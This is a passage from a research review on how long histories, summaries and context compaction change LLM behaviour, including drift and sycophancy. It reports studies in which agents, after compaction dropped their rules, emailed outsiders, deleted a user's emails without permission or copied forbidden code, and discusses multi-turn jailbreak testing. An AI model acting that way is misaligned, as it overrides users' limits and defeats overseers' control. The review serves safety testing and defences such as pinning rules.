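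The effect of editing a reply had almost no correlation with the reply's distance from the final request (−0.005). Keeping the last few turns word for word, as many products do, would therefore not reliably preserve the replies that made a difference in these conversations.

These edits leave out summaries as well as the user's reactions. Replacing a reply with "Acknowledged" removes everything the model said, so it does not test whether a one-sentence summary of the reply would have had the same effect as the reply.

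### One-sentence summaries of the replies

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with real conversations. The study used 350 chats of five to ten exchanges from two public collections, on subjects such as programming, business and creative writing. Four models, the strongest of them GPT-5.2, answered the users' later messages both with the full history and with a reduced one. GPT-5 judged which of the two replies was better and which stayed closer to the topic. Its quality judgements matched one researcher's in 74 of 80 cases.

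| What the model saw before the latest message | Models with comparable quality, out of 4 | Models that stayed on topic about as well, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 | 4 |
| Only the exchange just before | 3 | 4 |
| User's messages and a placeholder for each reply | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues had the model under test summarise each reply in exactly one sentence. The reduced histories took up about an eighth of the original context. "Comparable" is a fairly loose standard, since it includes cases where the reduced history did worse by a margin the researchers considered negligible. But the summaries often did better than the full replies.

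One reason is that many messages in real chats don't depend on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as new requests that a model could answer without any history. Another is that keeping the full replies in context can cause errors. In one chat, a user asked for code that used one method of analysing data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the old code that caused a bug, but it wrote a correct version when the old code wasn't in its context.

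A classifier found this sort of carry-over in 104 of 729 replies from GPT-5.2 (14.3%), spread over 59 of 150 conversations. Huang and colleagues retested 96 of the affected replies after replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the carry-over disappeared in all 96. This rules out length as the cause, but the result was close to guaranteed because a model cannot repeat a mistake from a reply that is no longer there. In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, which it had not written but which carried the assistant label.

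The study does not show that a summary can replace a conversation, because it kept the user's messages in full, including any pressure or false claims in them. In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the original chats, not from the models being tested. The researchers also removed conversations that a classifier had flagged as toxic, probably including many of those that safety testers care about most.

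### How both results can be true

Li and colleagues found that a single reply can determine whether a model succeeds, while Huang and colleagues found that a one-sentence summary can usually replace a reply. Both can be true because the finding about summaries concerns averages. Neutralisation also had a small average effect in Li and colleagues' study, but that average combined hundreds of conversations that improved with others that got worse. A summary that matches the full history in most conversations can still fail badly in the few where a particular reply matters.

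The two sets of conversations also differ in how much the user's messages depend on the assistant's replies. In the benchmark, the user's messages contain everything the model needs, so deleting a reply loses at most some finished work. In real chats, users refer to what the assistant wrote. The model cannot follow a request such as "make the second one shorter" if the earlier reply has been replaced with "Acknowledged", but a one-sentence summary may be enough. This would explain why placeholders slightly raised the average benchmark score but lowered quality in the chats.

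Safety testers usually care about rare failures, so a good average reassures them less than it would a company trying to save on computing costs. Suppose one-sentence summaries preserve a model's behaviour in 98 of 100 conversations, but the other two summaries omit the reply in which the model first agreed to help with something harmful. The average would hardly change, but the tester would miss the cases the test was meant to find.

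It is an open question whether refusals depend on single replies in this way. A model could build on an earlier agreement to help with a crime, as it could on a wrong assumption about a database, because both are text under the assistant label. But companies train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, and that training may make refusals less sensitive to earlier replies than arithmetic answers are.

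### More turns also mean more attempts

Some safety research compares single requests with whole conversations, and usually reports that models produce harmful replies more often in conversations. This comparison can mislead, because a user who sends 20 messages has 20 chances to get a harmful reply instead of one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a harmful reply to 5% of requests and that earlier turns have no influence. A test with one request per conversation would give a failure rate of 5%. A test with 20 requests per conversation, which counts the conversation as a failure if any reply is harmful, would give 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, by the same calculation as for the six edits. The longer conversations would look far more dangerous even though the earlier turns had changed nothing.

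*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks on models' safety training, notes that one attack method may outperform another because it uses better prompts, makes better decisions about when to change direction, or has "simply a larger search budget". That budget includes the number of turns and the number of times the attacker may start again. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, the extra attempts gave the piecewise condition more chances to succeed, so they cannot explain why it did worse.

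The simplest correction is to give both tests the same number of attempts. A tester who allows 20 messages in a conversation should also send 20 single requests, each in a new conversation, and count a failure if any of the replies is harmful. If the long conversation still fails more often, something other than the number of attempts is responsible.

Testers can also report how often replies are harmful at each turn. Salmani and Lewis did something similar and found a steep fall in safe replies. More attempts alone would not produce this fall, but the simulated user's messages also changed during the conversation, so the history, the new wording or both could have caused it.

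If a test stops at the first harmful reply, the rates for later turns are harder to interpret. A conversation reaches turn 20 only if the model has refused 19 times, so the conversations that remain will contain a larger share of the requests it refuses most firmly. The rate of harmful replies could stay flat or fall even if each conversation makes the model more willing to help.

Earlier messages can also help a later request succeed without affecting the model, because the user learns from each refusal and adjusts the next request. The last request might therefore also have worked in a new conversation. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that, on average, replaying about half of the messages from a successful sequence in a new conversation was enough to get equally far.

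A tester can compare an exact replay of the conversation with a single-turn replay of its final request, using the same number of samples for each. This separates the effect of the history from the user's search for wording that works. If the request succeeds equally often on its own, the conversation helped the user find the wording but did not make the model more likely to comply. A single-turn test that included that wording could then have exposed the same failure.

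## Replacing the history with a summary

The most direct way to test whether a summary can replace a conversation is to give the same model the same final request, once with the full conversation and once with the summary. Researchers have done this mainly with agents, for which compaction (replacing the history with a summary) is already routine. Most of these experiments test whether an agent still obeys a standing rule after compaction, so they measure a safety-relevant behaviour rather than task accuracy.

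### Rule-breaking after compaction

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule early in a session, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. (This paper is separate from the two by Chen, Zhang and colleagues.) A series of ordinary tasks then filled up the context. The final request was one whose obvious completion would break the rule, such as sending a contract draft to an outside lawyer. The agent had to respond with a single tool call, and a program checked that call for a violation, in this case by looking at the recipient's address. Using a program instead of a model to judge violations removes one source of noise.

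Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models under seven conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,323 episodes. Three of the conditions, with 189 episodes each, show the basic effect.

| Context before the final request | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history, including the rule | 0% |
| Summary of that history | 30% |
| Full history in which nobody stated a rule | 47% |

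The residual history effect on rule-breaking is 0 − 30 = −30 points, meaning that the model breaks rules less often with the full history than with a summary. Testing with summaries would therefore overstate rule-breaking in a product that never compacts its conversations, and replaying the full history would miss it in a product that does.

After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke a rule in 59% of episodes, GPT-5.4-mini in 41%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4%, while GLM-5.1 never broke one. DeepSeek did worse with a summary than when it had never received a rule (37%). Chen suggests that the summary made the forbidden task look like routine unfinished work, but with 27 episodes in each condition, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

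The effect also depended on whether training had taught the model the rule. Five of the nine tasks used company rules that a model has no reason to follow unless told to, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 points. The other four used rules that safety training also covers, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by only 6 points. Training stores such refusals in the model's weights, which compaction does not change.

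Chen's result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would start helping with a serious crime after compaction, because it concerns permissions and local restrictions, which exist only in the context. The effect of compaction also depends on where in the context the rule appears. In a test with three models, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from a user's instruction and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. It caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, because the program excluded that message from summarisation.

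### What the missing rule explains

A language model checked which summaries still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary left it out. In some of these episodes, Chen had planted text to make the rule more likely to be left out. In a smaller set of 81 compaction episodes, scored by a majority of three models, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 episodes where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where it did not.

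This is only a correlation, because a summary that omits the rule may also be worse in other ways. Chen therefore edited the summaries directly and tested them with GLM-5.1 as the agent. The agent broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary left it out, and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary. It also never broke the rule when given an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the history did not cause the violations. However, the histories that products usually compact are far longer.

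Chen then varied which model wrote the summary and which acted on it, testing all nine combinations of three models. Each combination had 15 episodes, all with company rules.

| Who wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's summaries led to few violations whichever model acted on them. But GLM, the most reliable agent in the main test, broke the rule in 53% of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. It did well in the main test mostly because its own summaries kept the rule. The acting model still makes a difference when the summary omits the rule, since Claude broke it much less often than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. A tester who uses a different model to write the summaries is therefore testing a different system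 from the one users have.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in longer simulated tasks, in which the agent takes several steps and a forbidden action becomes available only partway through. In one task, an agent has to help restore a failing online service. It may prepare a return to an earlier version of the software but must wait for the release owner's approval before carrying it out. The simulation records a violation only if the agent takes an unauthorised action, and the agent always has a permitted way to finish the task.

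The researchers gave five models one of three versions of the context, in four kinds of task.

| Context | Runs with an unauthorised action, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0 |
| Summary that keeps the restrictions | 0 |
| Summary that omits the restrictions | 87 |

The middle row is the most useful for a tester because it shows a summary that was good enough for this behaviour, although with no violations in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The 87% is less informative because Ying and colleagues designed the experiment so that the summary omitted the restrictions. It shows the effect of losing them, but not how often real summaries do. They also chose the four tasks with the highest violation rates out of ten and reused the same runs in this comparison, which inflates the figure. Across all ten tasks, the rate was 62%, and restoring the restrictions again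 reduced it to 0%.

In an earlier part of the study, which used six other tasks, agents that could see every restriction still took an unauthorised action in 9% of the runs where one was possible. The rate was 55% when the restrictions were missing. Telling the agent that a deadline was close had a much smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the restrictions were missing.

In a third experiment, putting the rule back closed only part of the gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, modelled the experiment on a February 2026 incident in which an agent reportedly began deleting a user's emails after compaction. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it into a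 summary and a scripted user told the agent to carry on. The researchers made 20 of these summaries and continued from each using five different user prompts, such as "Keep going."

No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summaries used in 25 sessions included the instruction, and agents deleted emails in 2 of those sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers kept the same summaries but repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

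The missing instruction thus accounts for 17 of the 30 points. Some of the other 13 points probably come from what the summaries contained. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had only asked for suggestions, so an instruction to wait would have contradicted the stated goal. In another, the agent wrote a sentence that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. The comparison with the period before compaction is also imperfect, because that period covers an earlier stage of the work. A stricter test would give the same "Keep going." message to an agent that still had the full history.

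Most of the gap in rule-following therefore comes from information lost in the summary. In the experiments by Chen and by Ying and colleagues, restoring a sentence or two removed all of the measured violations, even though the rest of the original conversation was still missing. The tests detected no further effect of the long conversation on this behaviour.

### How often real summaries lose rules

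Wang and colleagues also measured how often shortening a history removes what they call side constraints, which are instructions that govern how the model does a task and stay in force until the user changes them. They wrote 15, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder", and inserted one at the start of each history. The histories came from ordinary chats, tool-using agents and research agents, and were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for one model with a larger context window. They used GPT-5.4 to check whether the shortened version still contained the constraint, and its verdicts matched a person's on all 50 examples compared.

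On average, only 17% of the rules survived, but the eight methods performed very differently. The two that don't write summaries lost nearly every rule. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes less informative words. At the other extreme, GPT-5.4-mini preserved 98% of the rules in research sessions when its instructions included a heading for constraints, but only 7% in chats with the same instructions. Each chat history combined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could easily have assumed that a rule from the first one no longer applied.

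The methods did only slightly better with rules that people had written for their own purposes. The researchers collected 126 of these rules from reports of software problems, along with the sessions in which coding agents worked on those problems. No method preserved more than 29% of the rules.

Rules were a little more likely to survive the summary when they came late in the history, when the user repeated them, or when the user called them important. Explicitly asking the summariser to keep all of the user's rules also helped, but even then only 25% to 38% of the rules in the chats survived.

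Shorter summaries are more likely to omit rules. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. Few products would compress a session into 15 words, but the summaries in Wang and colleagues' tests ran to several hundred tokens and still omitted most rules. Summarising repeatedly makes the loss worse, because each new summary builds on the last. After four rounds of compaction in Chen's test, agents broke the rule 78% of the time.

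### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

Because compaction removes so much, it might make agents do worse on long tasks. Salle and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild existing programs from scratch or train small language models. The researchers varied the amount of compaction by triggering it at different token counts, from 380,000 down to 160,000.

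For GPT-5.4, this raised the average number of compactions per run from 2 to 15, but its scores barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were just as stable, with an average of up to about 6 compactions per run. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on reproducing papers. Gemini rarely filled its context, so its results provide little evidence about compaction.

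To prevent cheating, three rules barred the agent from copying the program it was rebuilding, using the internet or submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93. Part of that increase may reflect which runs reached a tenth summary, since GPT models summarised their history more often than Claude and dropped more rules each time. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. All three models had instructions to keep any constraints "that should persist".

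The scores stay high because the agent can recover what it needs for the task. No user changes the goal along the way, and the agent's work is saved in files that it can read again after compaction. But the rules were only in the first message, so the agent cannot look them up once a summary omits them. The score also measures whether the rebuilt program works, so an agent that copies the program can still score very well. A developer who looked only at the score would conclude that compaction is harmless.

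Salle and colleagues found the same imbalance in real use. In the 44 coding sessions they examined, users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them, far more than in Wang and colleagues' tests. Summaries dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could change. Summarisers probably tend to keep whatever helps the work continue, and an agent can continue without knowing what it must not do.

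This study measured whether rules survived compaction, and it doesn't show that losing the rules caused agents to cheat. In the runs where agents cheated, they had started before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues point out that the cheating could instead have caused the rules to be lost, since an agent that is already copying the original program has little reason to write "do not copy" in its summary.

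### Keeping the rules outside the summary

The obvious remedy is to store the rules separately and have the program add them back word for word after every compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning. The program can also check that the new context still contains them. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, and with it none of the seven models broke a rule in the main test. With pinned rules, three of the models still completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

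Pinning works only for rules stated clearly enough to quote. It also doesn't establish who has the authority to change them. When a later message was presented as coming from the operator and cancelled the pinned rules, agents broke them in 17% of episodes. When the rules were labelled as ones that no message in the conversation could override, the rate fell to 10%.

The program also has to find the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a list, which the program then attaches to the summary. This method preserved between 90% and 95% of the rules, depending on the type of history.

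A summary with the rule attached led to better behaviour than the full history did, which is the more surprising result for safety testing. In one test, gpt-oss-120b could reply freely or call tools, under six rules that ranged from not opening a confidential folder to always searching the web before answering.

| Context | Replies that obeyed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 28% |
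| Full history with the rule at the start | 73% |
| Summary made from the history with the rule | 32% |
| Summary followed by the rule | 99.7% |

The summary alone was barely better than having no rule, as in the other studies. But the model failed to follow the rule about a quarter of the time even when the rule was still in its context, 100,000 tokens back. At that distance, the rule had almost no effect on two smaller models. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen3-30B picked the answer that obeyed the rule 45% of the time without the rule, 46% with the rule in the history, and 99.9% when the rule came after a summary.

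In these cases the residual effect has the opposite sign from the one in Chen's main test. A tester who replaced the long history with a summary and a clearly stated rule would find almost no violations, while users with the full history would see many. Restoring lost information does not reproduce the original behaviour if the model was already using that information poorly. However, the comparison both shortens the history and moves the rule to the end of the context. Repeating the rule at the end of the full history would show which change matters.

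### When a condensed history gives better answers

Shortening a conversation also removes material that was making the model's answers worse. Shnaidman's neutral summary stopped most models from being influenced by a false claim that the user had already withdrawn. Shortening can help task accuracy too. In *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a separate program condensed the chat history in the background during the conversation, keeping only what it classified as essential. This cut tokens by up to 72% in ten-turn conversations. Across 13 models, accuracy stayed the same or improved, and the accuracy gap between instructions given in pieces and instructions given all at once narrowed.

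These results measure accuracy, not whether models refuse requests or follow rules. They fit the finding that models hold on to their own early mistakes when a conversation gives them information piece by piece, because a condensed history can leave those mistakes out. But a summariser that drops both the assistant's wrong guesses and the user's restrictions would improve accuracy while making the agent more likely to do something forbidden.

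### Stored profiles and agreement with the user

Some chat products carry over a short memory profile of the user instead of a summary. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared such profiles with the conversations they came from. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full conversation or a memory profile drawn from it, followed by a request for personal advice.

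The ten advice requests came from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a dispute, and in all ten, readers had blamed the person asking. GPT-4o classified a reply as sycophantic if the reply did not suggest that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the full conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
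| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, the condensed profile increased sycophancy more than the full conversation did. However, only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have had more influence than the information about the user. Llama's opposite result is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had to discard the 38% of conversations after which the model produced gibberish.

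Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, came closer to separating these causes. They generated short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or a moral question. They then asked the model a related multiple-choice question, giving it either the conversation or notes on it from one of three commercial memory systems. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without any history switched to the answer that the user's belief implied.

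On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the conversation and 41.2% of the time when given notes from Mem0, the worst of the three systems. With notes from the other two, it switched 34.3% and 18.1% of the time. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where it switched 1.1% of the time with the conversation and at most 3.7% with the notes.

The notes tended to record what the user believed and leave out the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the rate of switching was about the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken belief (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake, because the correction was then in the user's own words. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with a prose summary of similar length that covered both speakers, the rate dropped from 41.0% to 12.8%. As with the rules in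 the agent studies, leaving out the assistant's objections changes the behaviour, and putting them back mostly restores it.

The form of the text mattered as well. The researchers varied the content and its presentation separately, again on the moral questions.

| Content | Presented as memories about the user | Presented with minimal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted notes | 31.2% | 27.7% |
| The complete conversation | 21.4% | 12.6% |

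Even when the model received every word of the conversation, presenting it as memories raised the rate from 12.6% to 21.4%. GPT-5.2's rate was roughly 6% when it received the same conversation as ordinary turns, well below both figures. Since no information was missing, part of the effect must come from how the text was labelled and laid out.

The full record can also make a model defer to the user. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on factual questions with and without an earlier dialogue in which the user had revealed a related belief or preference. With the complete dialogue, the model followed the user's view 45% of the time, up from 27%, and its accuracy fell from 49% to 31%. On Bensal and colleagues' moral questions, the effect of the full conversation depended on what the assistant had said in it. The rate of switching was 15.5% when the assistant had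 supported the mistaken belief and 5.3% when the assistant had argued against it.

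## Drift in long conversations and working sessions

Researchers test a model at intervals during a conversation to find out when its behaviour changes and whether it keeps changing. Replacing the history with a summary can't show this, because it compares the two contexts at only one point.

### Probing a coding session without disturbing it

Ding and colleagues built their ContextEcho benchmark from 57 working sessions donated by 29 people. The donors had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, or OpenAI's, Codex CLI, mostly to write software. The session the researchers studied most closely has 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps, counting messages from both sides. They copied it at 12 points and asked each model up to 25 questions, using a separate copy for each question.

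Five of the questions concern the assistant as a programmer, for example "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each reply from 0 (the assistant's usual manner was gone) to 3 (it was fully intact). After meaningless filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it has no personal preferences, a reply that scored 3. After several thousand steps of the real session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant", a reply that scored 0.

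The drift gap at step *t* is the average difference between the two scores over the *n* questions *p*:

drift gap(*t*) = (1/*n*) × Σ [*J*_filler(*t*, *p*) − *J*_real(*t*, *p*)].

A positive gap means the real session moved the model further from its usual manner than filler of the same length did. Of the 23 models tested on this session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. The table gives a selection of the gaps, averaged over the 12 points.

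| Model | Score after filler | Score after the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A small gap does not always mean that the assistant is stable. Opus 4.1 was already stating preferences freely after filler, where it scored only 0.88, so its score had little room to fall.

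Naming a favourite language is harmless, and Ding and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank models by safety. Their test of whether models follow a simple instruction comes closer to a safety-relevant behaviour. They asked for a single terminal command with no introduction or formatting, and checked the replies with a program. Four Claude models followed the instruction 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. Even when the models followed it, their replies were several times as long after real sessions. In a test of Sonnet 4.6, the effect disappeared when the instruction specified the exact characters of the answer, and newer models mostly passed strict format tests anyway.

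### Results across all 57 sessions

The researchers then ran Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions. Its average gap was 0.165 (95% confidence interval 0.129 to 0.201), much smaller than most of the gaps in the first session. They tested other models on ten of the sessions, adding three newer models in September 2026.

| Model | Average drift gap over ten sessions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.20 |
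| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 | 0.01 |

Newer models are not reliably more stable. Opus 4.8 hardly drifted, while Opus 5 drifted more than any other model in the study, so a tester can't assume that a result for one version holds for the next.

All of these gaps compare a real session with filler, but testers who use short prompts usually start from an empty context. Ding and colleagues report a gap of 0.684 against an empty context, compared with 0.200 against Lorem ipsum. The difference implies that meaningless text alone produced about 0.48 points of the gap, more than twice as much as the real content added. Length and turn structure therefore account for most of the gap between a fresh chat and a working session, at least on this measure, and a short summary cannot reproduce them.

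### The kind of work or the particular session

Path dependence would require the content and order of the earlier session to affect the model's later behaviour. Ding and colleagues' results count against it here. Scores after scrambled sessions differed from scores after the true history by only 0.018 points, and scores after unrelated sessions differed by only 0.013. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

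The timing also suggests that the gap comes from the kind of work rather than the particular session. In more frequent measurements near the start of the main session, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps, but after 25 its gap was 0.68, close to its average of 0.72 over the whole session. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards. Most measurements gave the model only about 30,000 characters of the session, which would hide any effect that grows with length. A repeat with uncut sessions also found no growth, although its interval allowed a change of up to about 0.18 points in either direction.

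If 25 steps of ordinary coding change a model's manner as much as several thousand do, testers could use a short excerpt from almost any coding session instead of the long session. Nobody has shown that the same is true of refusals.

Compaction changed the gap by an average of −0.03 over 169 events (confidence interval −0.074 to 0.019). The interval lies within the margin of 0.08 that Ding and colleagues set in advance, but that margin is about half of Sonnet 5's average gap, so compaction could still remove a good part of the drift. In the main session, the second measurement also came 100 steps after each compaction. A model that drifts within 25 steps could have returned to normal and drifted again by then.

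The study took measurements before and after natural compactions. It had filler and shuffled-history controls, but it did not ask the model the same question at the same point in the session, once with the full session and once with a summary.

### Judges and borrowed transcripts

The size of the measured drift depends heavily on which model grades it. When Ding and colleagues had models from five families grade the Sonnet 5 replies, the average gap ranged from −0.116 with a GPT judge to 0.166 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the judges disagreed about whether Sonnet 5 had drifted at all. Their combined estimate was 0.037, about 1% of the scale. They agreed more about which models drift most, and all of them ranked Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The terminal-command test doesn't need a judge, so it is firmer evidence that real sessions affect a model's behaviour.

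The other weakness is in the comparison of 23 models. Claude had written the assistant's side of the main session, so when GPT and Gemini models continued it, some of their apparent drift may have been imitation of Claude's style. In the same model, sessions from Claude Code produced about twice as much drift as sessions from Codex CLI. This is consistent with imitation, though the two groups of sessions also differ in other ways. Nobody has measured how far most of the 23 models drift in their own sessions.

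### A short message that brings the assistant back

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift with an "anchor", a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens placed between the session and the test question. The exchange states that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then demonstrates a one-line answer to a request for a terminal command. The anchor raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91 in ten sessions with Sonnet 5. The score stayed near the maximum when about 100 further messages of the session followed the anchor.

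The reminder is less of a fix than this suggests, because it practically gives the model the answer to a question about favourite languages. Exchanges in the same format about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16, so some of the recovery comes from any orderly interruption. The score was 2.99 when the reminder was given both before and after the session.

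The anchor still matters for summaries, because a few lines near the end of the context outweighed much more earlier text, as with the single refusal that cancelled dozens of harmful examples. A summary that opens with "You are a helpful AI assistant" could by itself restore the model's usual manner, and a tester would then see none of the drift that users see in the full session.

### When to intervene, and with what

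If a reminder helps, a developer has to decide when to send it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared reminders sent on a fixed schedule with reminders sent only after a monitor had detected drift. They simulated 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which a student with ADHD told a friend about school. Four current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played the student.

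After every four turns, four judges rated the latest turns on 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. Scores fell from the start in every condition, and the last column shows how much each method slowed the decline once it could take effect.

| Intervention | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
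| Two-sentence reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full character description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full character description, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Intervening only when a monitor detected drift had no clear advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule, even though the monitored conversations typically received four or five interventions and the scheduled ones three. Leins and colleagues suggest that a monitor always reacts late because drift must be large enough to notice before it triggers an intervention.

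The tailored instruction did far better than the rest, partly because the model that wrote it saw the 18 rated symptoms, with the current and intended score for each, and could tell the student exactly what the judges would look for. The study also never used this instruction on a fixed schedule, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from its content and how much from its timing.

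Each intervention stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady over the intervals that included an intervention and fell by about 5 points over the others. The reminder seems to work mainly while the model can read it, and its influence on later replies is weak. Ding and colleagues left their anchor in the context, which may be why its effect lasted.

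The drift here ran in the opposite direction from the drift in the coding sessions. The student's assigned character faded, probably towards the assistant's ordinary manner. Some of the decline may not be drift, because the judges saw only the latest four turns, and a student who has moved on from the day's troubles will show fewer symptoms. Comparing the interventions avoids much of this problem, since all the conversations had the same scenario. The study had a control without interventions, but none with a summary or a shuffled history.

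### Does drift level off?

The student's scores were still falling at turn 28, whereas the coding sessions showed an early shift and then little change. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift generally settles at a stable level. They had small open models rewrite a passage under fixed rules while the user kept asking for a more casual style. In a second task, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn, the researchers compared the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 gave to the next tokens. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*ₜ, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

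To describe the path of this divergence, Dongre and colleagues wrote

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + noise − *δ*ₜ,

where *g* is the systematic change from one turn to the next and *δ*ₜ is the effect of a reminder. They then fitted a straight line to the changes:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *D*ₜ + noise.

If *b* is negative, divergence tends to fall after a high value, and its expected change is zero at −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so −*a*/*b* was 20.4. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a restoring force that keeps drift within bounds.

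A negative slope would also appear without any such force. Suppose the divergence at each turn is a fixed average *m* plus random noise, independent of earlier turns. After an unusually high value, the next one will probably be lower because the high value was a fluke. The expected change is *m* − *D*ₜ, a line with a slope of exactly −1. The fitted slopes without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, so two of the three are about what pure noise would produce. With reminders, Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of −2.44. Taken literally, this would make each deviation 1.44 times as large as the last and opposite in sign, so the divergence would swing more and more widely instead of settling down. With only eight turns per conversation, the slopes are probably too uncertain to interpret.

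The comparison with GPT-4.1 is also hard to interpret, because a small Llama model differs from GPT-4.1 at the first turn, before any history could cause drift. A flat line may reflect only that permanent difference. To detect drift, a researcher would have to compare the model with itself in a fresh context.

The evidence on reminders is somewhat better. In the customer conversations, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's five-point rating of how well the model kept to its goal by about half a point or more. In the rewriting task, though, the estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The reminders restated task goals, not safety rules, and the study did not use summaries or shuffled histories.

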